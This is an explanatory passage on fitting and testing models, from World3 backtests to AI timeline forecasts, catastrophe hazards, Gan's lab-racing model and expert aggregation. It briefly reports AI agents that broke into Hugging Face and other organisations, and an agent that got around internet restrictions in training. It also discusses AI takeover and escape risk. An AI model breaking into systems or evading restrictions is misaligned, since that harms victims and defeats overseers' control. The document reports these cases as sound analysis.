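| Population | −6% | −5% | −5% | −11% |
| Food per person | −15% | −14% | −12% | −10% |
| Human welfare | −4% | −2% | −1% | −1% |
| Ecological footprint | +15% | +19% | +18% | +13% |
| Times closest, all ten variables (ties count for each) | 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Later outcome | Collapse from depletion | Collapse from pollution | Moderate decline | No collapse |

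Herrington concluded that the data best fit two scenarios, one with doubled resources and one with rapid technological progress. Both imply that growth will stop within a decade or so, but only one ends in collapse. The two barely differ before 2020, so it was impossible to tell from the data which one the world was following.

The last column shows that the stabilised world's latest value is the closest to the data on food and ties for closest on welfare, even though that scenario assumes humanity changed its priorities in 2002, which did not happen. Herrington counted rapid technology as the best match for welfare only because the other three scenarios missed the limit on the rate of change, and she warned that another year of data could alter that.

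Graham Turner's earlier comparisons, which used the 1972 version of the model, had found that the business-as-usual scenario fitted best. The choice of data and model version was therefore enough to change both the best-fitting scenario and the predicted cause of decline.

### Letting the parameters move

Herrington took World3's parameters as given, but in 2015 Pasqualino and others adjusted them to fit data from 1995 to 2012. According to Herrington, they found that society had invested more in services, food productivity and pollution control than the doubled-resources scenario assumed.

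Pasqualino and others fitted the model twice, once with resource depletion and pollution switched off and once with both switched on. In both fits, the capital needed per unit of output was 3.64 for industry and about 0.58 for services. The 18 years of data gave almost the same economic parameters whether or not the model included environmental limits. They didn't run the fitted model beyond 2012, because there is no data for estimating those limits until the world has overshot them.

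Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, did run their version forward. They let 35 parameters vary and compared eight variables with data for the past 50 years, or 30 for services. Their program tried a range of values for each parameter in turn, kept the set with the lowest overall error, and started again from there. The overall error ended up 18 percent lower than in business as usual, although the error for human welfare doubled. These are some of the largest changes:

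| Parameter | Listed default | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime of industrial capital | 2 years | 15.2 years |
| Delay before pollution takes effect | 20 years | 116 years |
| Delay before health services take effect | 20 years | 38 years |
| Share of the working-age population in the labour force | 75% | 102% |
| Time to develop urban and industrial land | 10 years | 0.5 years |

The first default, a capital lifetime of two years, is probably a mistake. Half the capital would wear out each year, and because a year's output is at most a third of the capital stock, industry would shrink even if it reinvested everything. The usual value is 14 years. Wolfram gives 2 years as the lifetime of agricultural inputs, so the table may show that value instead. With a default of 14 years, the largest change on the list falls from 662 percent to 9 percent.

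The other values show how a fit can go wrong. The fitted labour force is larger than the working-age population, which is impossible, so that parameter is presumably making up for something missing elsewhere in the model, as the parameters did when Rahmandad and Sterman fitted an averaged model to their epidemics. The 116-year delay is more than twice as long as the period the data cover, and it comes from fitting World3's pollution stock to atmospheric carbon dioxide. Costa-Alves and colleagues point out that this stock is meant to represent persistent toxic chemicals, which don't behave like greenhouse gases.

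In the recalibrated model, food production peaks higher and a few years later than in the business-as-usual scenario. Industrial output also peaks higher, but slightly earlier. Pollution peaks about 50 years later, and Nebel and colleagues describe that peak as lower in two passages of their paper and higher in another. Resource depletion still causes a collapse, which begins between 2024 and 2030.

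*A New Calculation of Global Trends*, a commentary on the result, treats it as a tool for predicting the date of the collapse. Nebel and colleagues warn against this, saying that the timing of the peak is unreliable because resources and pollution are the hardest sectors to compare with data. They also consider the model's equations valid only while the curves are rising, since a collapse would change the social and economic relationships behind them.

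The fitted size of the resource stock depended on where the search began. When the program started with the doubled stock, it settled on 30 percent more resources than in business as usual. When it started with the business-as-usual stock, it settled slightly below that starting value. Both searches ended with similar errors, even though the size of this stock determines whether depletion or pollution ends growth in World3.

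### Does a good fit support the predicted collapse?

Critics of *The Limits to Growth* mostly accepted that growth had been exponential, but objected to what the book's model, World3, assumed would happen next. Economists such as Robert Solow argued that scarcity would raise prices, which would lead people to use less, find substitutes and invent alternatives. World3 has no price mechanism. A group at the University of Sussex wrote *Models of Doom*, which American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* describes as the most carefully argued rebuttal. In an article on Forrester's world modelling, William Nordhaus objected to "measurement without data".

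Some of the criticism was unfair. Every turning point in the 1972 book's graphs came after 2000, so it is a myth that the book predicted resources would run out by 1990. Defenders also point out that output still declines in several scenarios with much faster technological progress than the world has ever had. When Turner repeated the parameter changes that critics had used to show how sensitive the model was, the timing and size of the collapse changed, but the pattern of overshoot and collapse remained.

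This is the defenders' best argument, but it has a limit. Costa-Alves and colleagues note that the collapse follows from World3's feedback loops and doesn't depend on fine-tuning its parameters, so varying the parameters tests their values but not the structure that produces the collapse. The dispute with Solow is about structural uncertainty, meaning doubt about which variables and equations belong in the model. Rerunning a model that has no price mechanism can't show what adding one would do, however many runs are made.

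Critics who expect prices to prevent a collapse also need evidence. Herrington cites findings that taxes don't fully reflect the costs of pollution and depletion, and that fossil-fuel subsidies amount to 6.4 percent of the world economy. Distorted prices may not prevent a collapse. On the other hand, fossil fuels turned out to be more plentiful than the 1972 business-as-usual scenario assumed. World3's resource stock can only fall, but Costa-Alves and colleagues note that proved reserves grew during the period they studied because discoveries outpaced extraction.

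World3's long record is still some evidence for it, since a model that had badly missed the growth of population and industry would deserve little trust about anything later. But a model can match that growth with the right growth rates and the wrong limits. Nebel and colleagues see signs of a turning point in the recent data, including a fall in human welfare after 2019 and a higher death rate in 2020. Both coincided with the COVID-19 pandemic, a kind of short-term shock that World3 can't reproduce, so it would be rash to count them as evidence for the model.

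### Two S-curves

A model's parameters are identifiable if the available data single out one set of values, rather than leaving many that fit equally well. In World3, the effect of pollution on mortality is clearly not identifiable. The model assumes that pollution raises mortality only above a threshold. Costa-Alves and colleagues found that pollution stayed below that threshold from 1970 to 2020, so data from those years cannot show how many people higher pollution would kill.

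A much smaller model has the same problem. Suppose a quantity x follows an S-curve:

dx/dt = 0.5x (1 − x/M)

It starts at 1 and grows at nearly 0.5 a year at first, then slows as it approaches the ceiling M. The table compares a ceiling of 100 with a ceiling of 1,000.

| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 1.06 |
| 8 | 35.5 | 51.8 | 1.5 |
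| 12 | 80.3 | 287.7 | 3.6 |

After four years the curves differ by about 6 percent, which ordinary measurement error could hide. In practice a modeller wouldn't know the growth rate either, which makes the curves even harder to tell apart. If the lower curve grows at 0.515 instead of 0.5, the two stay within 1.5 percent of each other for the first four years but still differ 3.5-fold in year 12.

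More frequent measurements help only if they are very accurate. Otherwise, a modeller has to wait for growth to slow before the curves can be told apart. If the ceiling represents a limit on AI capability, the modeller can detect it only after capability has come fairly close to it, and by then the decisions that depended on it may already have been made.

### The same trouble in AI trends

The historical record for AI is shorter than the one for World3, but capability has changed a great deal within it. METR's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that an AI completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time at 89 days for models released since 2024 and about 196 days for the whole series since 2019.

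The faster trend implies about 290-fold growth over the next two years, and the slower one about 13-fold. In the same table, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, had a horizon of 320 minutes. After two years, that would grow to about 1,570 hours (roughly nine months of full-time work) on the faster trend, or about 70 hours (less than two working weeks) on the slower one.

The longer series contains the shorter one, so their doubling times aren't independent measurements that a modeller could average. A modeller who thinks progress permanently sped up in 2024 should use the recent trend, while one who thinks the recent models were a lucky run should give more weight to the older data. The doubling times can't settle which view is right, because calculating each one already requires assuming an answer.

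METR revised its estimates in March 2026, lowering the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. Even if the whole cut fell on the last model in a two-year series, an 89-day doubling time would lengthen only to about 93 days. The choice of years affects the doubling time far more. In May, the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* put the doubling time at 4.2 months for a stricter version of the measure, in which the AI must succeed 80 percent of the time. That implies about 52-fold growth in two years.

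METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Both two-year projections are well above that, so without harder tasks METR couldn't tell which had come true.

Small differences in the assumed shape of the trend also matter. One parameter in the AI Futures Model determines whether each doubling of the time horizon comes sooner than the last. Kwa reports in his METR research note that changing this parameter can move the date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. He thinks the time horizon is too poorly defined to determine the parameter's value, and bases his own model on estimates of how much AI speeds up research.

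### Why a backtest is hard

In a backtest, a modeller fits a model to early data and compares its forecast with later data held back from the fit. Turner's comparisons were a backtest of the 1972 version of World3. Kwa would like to backtest his model of AI research using data from before 2026, but thinks this is probably infeasible. AI did very little AI research before 2025, and the model is mainly meant to predict the effect of automation.

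Under Kwa's formula for research output, if AI did 5 percent of research tasks and labour had an exponent of 0.2, automation would raise output by about 1 percent. So small a change would be hard to see in estimates of algorithmic progress, which Kwa calls highly uncertain. Models with and without the automation loop would therefore fit the record before 2025 equally well.

Historical data can still help estimate the other parameters. When software efficiency grows at a steady rate in Kwa's model, the parameter for diminishing returns equals the logarithmic growth rate of research output divided by that of efficiency. Kwa assumes efficiency grows fivefold a year, so his range of 0.3 to 1 for this parameter corresponds to research output growing between 1.6-fold and 5-fold a year. Better records of staff and computing power at AI companies would narrow that range, although estimating research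 output from them requires the formula's other exponents.

Kwa suggests collecting new data on automation itself. Researchers could run repeated trials of how much AI speeds up programmers, or give older models the tasks that people now assign to newer ones. Both would show how quickly capability turns into automation, one of the two parameters that affect his forecast most.

### What years without a catastrophe can show

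The hazard rate is even harder to estimate, because the record contains no AI catastrophe. That absence rules out very high hazards but little else. At a constant hazard of 6.2 percent a month, the world would still have a 5 percent chance of getting through four years without a catastrophe. So four years without one are barely compatible with a 53 percent risk per year.

A hazard that changes over time is harder to estimate from the record than a constant one. In Gan's racing scenario, where most of the hazard comes in the last three months of an 18-month takeoff period, the labs get through the first 15 months unharmed 71 percent of the time. An observer in month 15 might mistake that clean record for a sign of safety. If the catastrophe were extinction, no one would be left to fit a model to a record that included it.

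Modellers sometimes use near misses, which are more common than disasters. But to convert a count of incidents into a hazard, they need to know the chance that an incident becomes a catastrophe. If there are ten serious incidents a year and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of escalating, the yearly risk is 1 percent. If the chance is 1 in 10, the yearly risk is about 65 percent. Modellers can't tell from the incident count alone which figure is closer.

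### One observation of a response delay

Incidents are more useful for estimating how quickly people react. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR later found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. The dates below come from the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and from news outlets including Fortune, Axios and the Associated Press.

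| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July | The attack begins | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses it | 5 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them | 9 |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training for two weeks | 38 |
| By 11 September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an investigation of OpenAI | About 60 |
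| 29 September | Six technology companies and the US President sign the White House accord | 80 |

This looks like the path from harm to regulation in WillPetillo and colleagues' model, with a delay at each step. A modeller might be tempted to set the company delay at 38 days and the government delay at 80.

However, a single delay is weak evidence about the average. Suppose a company that hasn't yet responded is equally likely to do so on any given day. A response after 38 days is then compatible, at the usual 95 percent level, with an average delay of anywhere from 10 days to about four years. With the illustrative values used earlier for regulation that chases growth, the balance held only if the delay was shorter than 1.6 years. We can't tell from this one observation whether companies' average delay is below that threshold.

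The figure for government is weaker, because the accord isn't a binding limit on development. If the modeller wants the delay before such a limit, this episode shows only that it was longer than 80 days. It's also unclear which events were responses to the attack. OpenAI was also worried at the time about the capabilities of its forthcoming model. Anthropic paused some work in August, but it had found that its models had broken into three other organisations. Axios reported that a Federal Trade Commission investigation of the AI companies, confirmed on 30 September, had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack.

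A governance loop also needs a strength, meaning how much a given amount of harm slows development. To estimate it from this episode, a modeller would have to know how fast OpenAI would have advanced without the pause. The company restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August, so the response also faded. A model in which regulation only accumulates would not reproduce that.

More incidents will provide more delays to measure, but companies and governments learn from each incident, so later delays may not come from the same distribution as the first. On 20 September, another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. Within five days the company had announced a broader pause. It may have learned to react faster after July, or the decision may have been easier because the agent was caught during training and the company already knew what to look for.

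## Fitting a model to expert judgement

History is a poor guide to the hazard, so a modeller who needs a value for it has to rely on somebody's judgement. That judgement can enter the model as an input, a target that the output must match, or a check that rules out implausible results. Each use can make the model seem to support a belief that someone put into it.

The most familiar way for expert judgement to enter a model is through its inputs. For example, a forecaster estimates how much AI speeds up programmers, and the model turns the estimate into a date. A forecaster who already expects a certain date may lean towards estimates that produce it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that this could have happened subconsciously with the AI Futures Model, although its developers mostly avoided looking at results while choosing values.

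Kokotajlo made three estimates of when coding would be fully automated, one from programmers' speed-up, one from AI companies' revenue and one from METR's time horizon. They were basically the same, which made him somewhat more confident. But he had guessed the parameters for all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three people working separately.

To fit a model to a target, the modeller adjusts the parameters until the model reproduces a chosen output. The model can then show what else would follow from the target, but it can't provide evidence that the target is correct. For example, Gan's racing labs face a 75 percent risk because Gan chose that figure as the target.

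WillPetillo and colleagues used judgement to check their pause model, and revised it after it produced implausible output. This catches mistakes, but a team that revised its model after every surprising result would also have discarded Forrester's finding that free job training raised unemployment.

Forecasters also adjust results after running a model. Brendan Halstead, another of the AI Futures Model's developers, thought its 70 percent chance of fully automated coding by January 2030 was overconfident and lowered it to 60 percent. Such changes may well improve a forecast, but they make its accuracy a poorer test of the model's equations.

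### Where Gan's numbers come from

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes that the US government cap the existential risk each AI company may run. Outside assessors would judge that risk from safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. The post illustrates how a cap might work with numbers given "for the sake of example". Its imaginary assessors expect a full-speed takeoff period of 1.5 years and a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover. The cap lowers that chance to around 40 percent.

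Gan uses these as targets, adds further assumptions, and fits what remains.

| Origin | Values |
|---|---|
| The AI Futures Project's example | 18-month takeoff period; 75% risk at full speed; 40% risk under safety cases; three companies |
| Gan's assumptions | A 12-month pause to stand in for the safety-case rules; the split between state and step hazard; how much of the hazard comes late; growth in computing power; how computing power is divided; the size of the prize; the discount rate |
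| Fitted | The scale of the hazards; the speed of research; the productivity of safety research; the sensitivity of the contest |

To fit the productivity of safety research, Gan imagines a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period. Capability and computing power both stand still, but safety research continues. A 40 percent risk corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.511, and a 75 percent risk to 1.386, so the productivity σ has to satisfy

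0.511 = 0.018 + 1.386 × e^(−12σ)

The 0.018 is the danger of waiting a year, and the last term is the later danger after a year of extra learning. Solving the equation gives 0.086 units of knowledge a month, the rate in Gan's equation for safety knowledge.

The weakest step in this reasoning is treating the rules as a 12-month pause. The AI Futures Project's rules would slow companies down, but they would also encourage safer designs, better monitoring and the withdrawal of AI systems caught misbehaving. Gan attributes the whole drop from 75 to 40 percent to a year of learning. If the other measures account for part of that drop, safety research is less productive than Gan's value implies, and slowing down achieves less than it does in the model.

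Gan fits the sensitivity of the contest, κ, which is how much an early arrival improves a lab's odds of winning, so that racing labs choose the 50 percent research share. At that share, a month's delay by all three labs would reduce cumulative hazard by 0.0825. Without the contest, labs would refuse only reductions below 0.0075, so the contest has to explain the rest:

0.0825 = 0.0075 + 2κπ

where π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. This makes the contest responsible for 94 percent of the difference between what racing labs and a common rule require before accepting a month's delay. As Gan acknowledges, that percentage comes largely from the imposed 50 percent share.

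The equation also determines only the product κπ, not κ and π separately. Gan sets π at one half, which gives a κ of 0.075. The fit would be equally good with a κ of 0.15 and a prize worth as much as a surviving lab's other business (B in Gan's payoff), or with a κ of 0.05 and a prize worth nine times as much. But the size of the prize determines whether rivals respond to one lab's slight restraint by slowing down or speeding up, so a policymaker can't use the fit to predict which will happen.

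### Where no value fits

For some targets, no κ makes racing labs choose the 50 percent share. This happens if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months or the risk at full speed is below about 11.8 percent.

With a shorter takeoff period, the same 75 percent risk falls within fewer months, so each month spent at a given level of capability is more dangerous. At a 50 percent research share, a month's delay adds 6.4 percentage points of hazard through longer exposure if takeoff lasts 9 months, compared with 2.6 if it lasts 18. The benefit from extra safety knowledge is about 11 points in both cases. In the 9-month version, a κ that satisfies the equation makes a 50 percent share worse for a lab than any nearby share. If its rivals choose 50 percent, a lab does better by nearly stopping or by racing as fast as it can.

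When the risk is low, labs have little reason to slow down. At 10 percent, a month's delay by all three labs would reduce cumulative hazard by only 0.0063, and even without a contest labs would turn down a month's delay that reduced it by 0.0075. They would therefore pass the 50 percent share even if arriving early did not improve their chance of winning the prize. They would stay at 50 percent only if arriving early lowered that chance.

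The two failures show that short takeoff periods or low risks are incompatible with the 50 percent share in these equations, so a modeller who believes in them has to give up the share or change the equations. The failures don't show that short takeoff periods or low risks are unlikely, or that labs wouldn't race. When Gan keeps κ at 0.075 and shortens the takeoff period to 9 months, the labs put 95 percent of their computing power into capability research, finish in 7 months and run a 77 percent risk.

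Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the probability of catastrophe are 5 to 10 percent, and forecasts from the AI Futures Model with median takeoff periods of 9 to 18 months. Gan argues that a risk estimate for full-speed development should be higher than one that allows for the chance of slower development. That is fair, but it doesn't establish how much higher the estimate should be.

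The fit also fails if the 12-month pause leaves the risk above about 49 percent. Suppose safer designs, monitoring and the other benefits of safety cases accounted for 10 of the 35 percentage points by which the risk falls. The pause alone would then leave a 50 percent risk, and no value of κ would fit.

### What disagreement does to the result

Risks of 75 and 25 percent differ by a factor of three, but they imply cumulative hazards of 1.39 and 0.29, which differ by a factor of almost five. The equations use hazard, so experts may be further apart than their percentages suggest, especially at the high end, where a risk of 99 percent implies twice the cumulative hazard of a risk of 90 percent.

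Gan repeats the analysis at 25 percent. The common rule then sets a research share of 0.72 percent instead of 0.06, which by Gan's formula gives a takeoff period of about 48 months instead of 69. The rule reduces the risk to 3.8 percent, compared with 5.8 in the original scenario. The two experts would therefore agree on a long slowdown and nearly agree on the remaining risk, but they would disagree about how much the slowdown achieves, since it removes 21 percentage points of risk for one and 69 for the other.

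A second expert rarely provides every estimate a model needs. Gan also needed a figure for the risk under safety cases to run the model with the 25 percent estimate, and chose 10 percent so that safety cases would reduce cumulative hazard by the same proportion as before. Someone who thinks the risk is 25 percent because alignment is easy might expect safety cases to reduce it much further.

Modellers can combine experts' estimates into a single number in several ways. The table shows four of them for two equally weighted experts. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product.

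| Method | 75% and 25% | 75% and 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the probabilities | 50% | 40% |
| Average of the cumulative hazards | 57% | 51% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 50% | 28% |
| Geometric mean of the cumulative hazards | 47% | 23% |

The choice of average hardly matters for the closer pair, but for the other pair the highest result is more than twice the lowest. If a modeller thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, the average of the probabilities is the correct chance of catastrophe. The geometric means make more sense if both experts are estimating the same quantity with some error.

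Even a correct average can mislead inside a simulation that runs over time. If the modeller gives the 75 and 25 percent experts equal weight and the takeoff period passes without a catastrophe, the optimist should then get 75 percent of the weight, because that outcome was three times as likely if the optimist was right. A model with one averaged hazard rate can't represent this update.

The AI Futures Project proposes a regulatory cap of roughly 1 percent a month for each company, measured by a weighted average of assessors' estimates. If nine assessors with equal weights estimated 0.1 percent and a tenth estimated 10 percent, the average would be 1.09 percent and the company would exceed a 1 percent cap. The median would be 0.1 percent. A regulator who chooses how to combine the estimates is therefore also deciding, perhaps without realising it, whether one alarmed assessor can stop a company.

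### Forecasts made in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) in April and May. It defined AGI as a commercial AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from around the same time, forecast when a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

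| Forecasters | Milestone | Condition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute: experts | AGI | Most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists | Median 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute: superforecasters | AGI | The same | Median 2047 |
| Kokotajlo, April | AI preferred to all human programmers | Unclear | Median mid-2028 |
| Lifland, April | AI preferred to all human programmers | Unclear | Median mid-2030 |
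| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI preferred to all human researchers | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Probably in 2027 |

These dates are forecasts of different events. The experts' date of 2050 also applies only if the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave that an 80 percent chance. Without this condition, the chance of AGI would reach 50 percent in the late 2050s, judging from the panel's other figures.

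Different definitions can't explain most of the gap. The AI Futures Project also forecasts when AI will at least match top experts at virtually all mental work, a higher standard of skill than the institute's. In August, a reader's comment on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* noted that Kokotajlo's median for this was less than two and a half years away. Someone could accept both his date and the panel's only if they expected a very long deliberate slowdown, or many years to pass before such AI became cheap enough and the panel recognised it as AGI.

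Kokotajlo and Lifland also disagree, even though they use the same equations and share their evidence. In reply to the comment, Lifland said the lack of convergence was somewhat concerning. Individual forecasts can be unstable too. Another forecaster, commenting on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, first placed their own views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then checked their numbers and found they were close to Lifland's on both milestones.

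### How earlier forecasts have fared

Experts have tended to underestimate AI progress on short-term benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the length of the longest tasks that AI would complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos, so most of the increase expected by the end of the year had occurred in under three weeks.

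A rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December implies a doubling time of about seven months. At that pace, AI would reach eight hours in autumn 2027, but the experts' median date for this was 2030. The experts may have expected progress to slow, or may not have compared their two answers. A modeller can put both answers into a simple growth equation before using either, and ask the experts about any mismatch.

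The AI Futures Model's developers have erred in the other direction. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a very fast path to superhuman AI in *AI 2027*. They later explained that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were somewhat later. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* estimated that progress was at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. The forecasters were assessing their own predictions, and the result depended on which measures they included and how they combined them.

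Their forecasts have also moved back and forth. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. In April 2026, the forecasters moved their dates about a year and a half earlier. By November, they calculated from METR's estimates that AI was speeding up research as much as *AI 2027* had expected it to five months later. Since the 2025 shift came largely from changed assumptions, the range that any one version produces is probably too narrow.

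This record does not show who is right about catastrophe, because a forecaster can predict benchmarks well and still be badly wrong about whether a highly capable AI would escape human control.

Modellers also need to know exactly what a survey asked. In another survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what percentage of its panel would later judge AI progress to have been slow, moderate or rapid. An expert who expects 30 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" hasn't necessarily given rapid progress a 30 percent chance. The institute revised its report after critics found an error in how it treated this question, as comments on its *Introducing LEAP* describe.

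### Experts with different causal models

Averaging experts' inputs is riskiest when they agree on the overall risk for different reasons. In an invented example, a catastrophe happens only if an AI escapes control and nobody regains it in time. Ana puts the chance of escape at 90 percent and the chance that recovery then fails at 10 percent. Ben reverses the two figures, so both put the risk of catastrophe at 9 percent. A modeller who averages their inputs gets 50 percent for each step and a risk of 25 percent, almost three times either expert's estimate.

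The averaged model also loses Ana's and Ben's advice about which measure to prefer. Reducing the chance of failed recovery by five percentage points would halve Ana's estimate of the risk, while reducing the chance of escape by five points would lower it only to 8.5 percent. For Ben, the two effects are reversed. In the averaged model, both measures lower the risk to 22.5 percent, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

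Gan's model gives a more extreme case. Suppose one expert accepts Gan's value for the productivity of safety research and another thinks such research produces nothing. In the first expert's version, racing labs choose a 50 percent research share. In the second expert's version, delay only adds danger, so the labs go as fast as they can. At half of Gan's value, the average of the two, Gan found no research share that all three labs would keep, although both experts' versions have such an equilibrium.

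It is safer to run the model separately with each expert's complete set of assumptions and combine only the results, if at all. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* does something similar with its three methods of forecasting when coding will be automated. It runs each method separately, then mixes the forecasts using weights that each author chooses. If one method gives 2028 and another 2040, the mixture has two peaks, and a reader can see that hardly anyone expects 2034.

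The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) planned to carry expert disagreement through in this way. Its researchers mapped the main hypotheses about AI risk and how they depend on one another. In the longer term, they planned to turn the map into a quantitative model, using experts' probabilities and views about its structure. The model would run many times with randomly drawn values, based on some experts' estimates or a weighted average. Users could also substitute their own estimates and see, for example, how faster hardware progress would change the value of a particular approach to alignment.

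In *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, Martin, Chrisman and Englander (2023) made another attempt, using Analytica, a program for building models as diagrams of linked variables. They argue that polarisation makes it harder to understand whether AI poses an existential risk and what to do about it. An explicit model may help even if nobody changes their mind, because it can show people where they disagree. Two people might argue for hours about whether AI is dangerous before discovering that they agree on the total risk but disagree about recovery.

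A shared map can represent only the views of experts who accept its structure. If every route to catastrophe on the map runs through a sudden loss of control, someone who expects gradual disempowerment cannot record that view. They could give each step a low probability, but their answers would then look the same as an optimist's.

Conditional questions can show where experts disagree before anyone builds the model. With the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters what they would expect to happen if AI achieved various hypothetical results. METR ran the survey because people disagreed about what even accurate measurements of AI's research ability would imply. Modelling two experts who expect different things from the same hypothetical result probably requires different equations, and no choice of parameter values in a single model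 will represent them both.

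## Testing a model and drawing policy conclusions from it

A model can fit the historical record and reproduce an expert's estimates but still lead to bad policy. To test it, a modeller looks for conditions under which its conclusions fail. The tests that take the least work should come first, because subtler tests aren't worth running on a model with a mistake in its code.

### Units, code and extreme conditions

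Quantities that an equation adds must have the same units. In Gan's model, state hazard is a rate per month, while step hazard is a danger per unit of capability gained. Gan can add them only after multiplying step hazard by the capability gained per month. Mistakes of scale are easier to make. For example, a modeller who enters a 12 percent yearly chance of catastrophe as a monthly one gets a yearly risk of 78 percent.

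The code can also introduce errors even if the equations are correct. Gan's hazard rate reaches 1.20 a month by the end of the takeoff period. A program that updated once a month would multiply the chance of survival by 1 − 1.20, which gives a negative probability. With two updates a month, the chance of surviving a month at that rate is 16 percent, and with daily updates it is 29 percent, close to the correct figure of 30 percent. A modeller should therefore keep shortening the time step until the results stop changing.

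The program also has to use the values listed in its documentation. The AI Futures Model's website listed the effect of having AI as equivalent to having 1.6 times as many programmers, but the figure should have been 1.8. One of the developers learned of the mistake after Kwa used the published figure in a calculation.

In an extreme-conditions test, the modeller sets an input so high or low that the right answer is obvious. Sahoo's model fails this test because it has no term for recovery. An institution that took back every decision from AI and kept its staff fully occupied should slowly regain its lost skills, but in the model its capacity never changes.

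Some failures only limit what a model is good for. In Kwa's formula, research stops if there are no human researchers, even if AI can do 99.99 percent of the tasks. That hardly matters for a forecast in which AI companies keep hiring, but it means we can't use the formula to judge whether an AI that had escaped human control could go on improving itself.

### Which values change the answer

In a sensitivity analysis, the modeller varies the inputs to see which of them change the conclusion. A policymaker should care most about whether the ranking of policies changes, which may happen even when the forecast barely moves. A forecast may also move by years without affecting which policy is best.

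According to Kwa, a parameter called the doubling difficulty growth factor can move the AI Futures Model's date for fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. When this factor is below 1, each doubling of AI's time horizon is easier than the last. At 1 the horizon grows exponentially, and above 1 each doubling is harder than the last.

As a simplified example of why it matters so much, suppose the next doubling takes four months and AI can automate coding after either 8 or 15 more doublings.

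| Time each doubling takes | 8 doublings | 15 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less than the last | 1.9 years | 2.6 years |
| The same as the last | 2.7 years | 5.0 years |
| 10% more than the last | 3.8 years | 10.6 years |

The growth factor changes the date by about two years in one column and eight in the other, so its effect depends on a second guess, about how long a horizon AI needs. In the full model, the date also depends on the other parameters. With the growth factor at exactly 1, one developer's values for them gave 2035, while someone else who tried the model got 2042. The developers also allow growth factors above 1, which can delay the date indefinitely. The 21-year range therefore describes one set of trials and isn't a limit on the model's uncertainty.

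Errors in the measured time horizon matter less, provided they affect all AI models equally. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that one possible correction would lower the horizons of the best models by about 30 percent, though any reduction from 0 to 60 percent remains possible. If the horizon doubles every four months, a 30 percent cut delays the forecast date by about two months and a 60 percent cut by about five.

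The date in Kwa's own model depends most on β, which sets how quickly software progress gets harder, and 1/v, which sets how much more capable AI must become to automate more of the work. The sensitivity analysis in his METR note fixed one parameter at a time, drew the others at random from their ranges and recorded the median date. Even with β at 0.9, near the top of its range, the median was 2034. The median reached 2036 only when 1/v was above 3.6. At 3.6, going from 50 to 73 percent automation takes a 37-fold gain in efficiency. Dates after 2036 would generally require high values of both parameters.

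Kwa was less concerned about how much labour counts relative to computing power. Both grow quickly in his model, so shifting weight from one to the other changes little. But that holds only if computing power has no limit. If a government froze it, going from 50 to 99 percent automation would multiply research output by 1.5 with a labour exponent of 0.1 and by 3.9 with an exponent of 0.35. A parameter that hardly affects the forecast can therefore strongly affect how well a policy works, so modellers should repeat the sensitivity analysis under each policy they want to compare.

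Better data could narrow some of these ranges. Kwa argued that if AI did at most 20 percent of research tasks at the start of 2025 and about 38 percent a year later, automation was rising too fast for the latest dates to be plausible. A developer of the AI Futures Model replied that there was too little evidence about either the current speed-up or the shape of its trend. Kwa's argument is weak evidence for now because it depends on two rough estimates a year apart, but repeated measurements could make it much stronger.

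### Changing the equations

Structural uncertainty needs a different test, in which the modeller replaces an equation with another reasonable one and runs the model again. A conclusion fails the test if it holds only with the original equation. In the earlier resilience example, six ongoing harms made society collapse under one repair equation but left it with 70 percent of its resilience under another.

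Rebuilding a model can change a forecast more than new evidence does. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gave a forecast three to five years later than its predecessor's, while news over the next few months moved Kokotajlo's median forecast by only about a year and a half.

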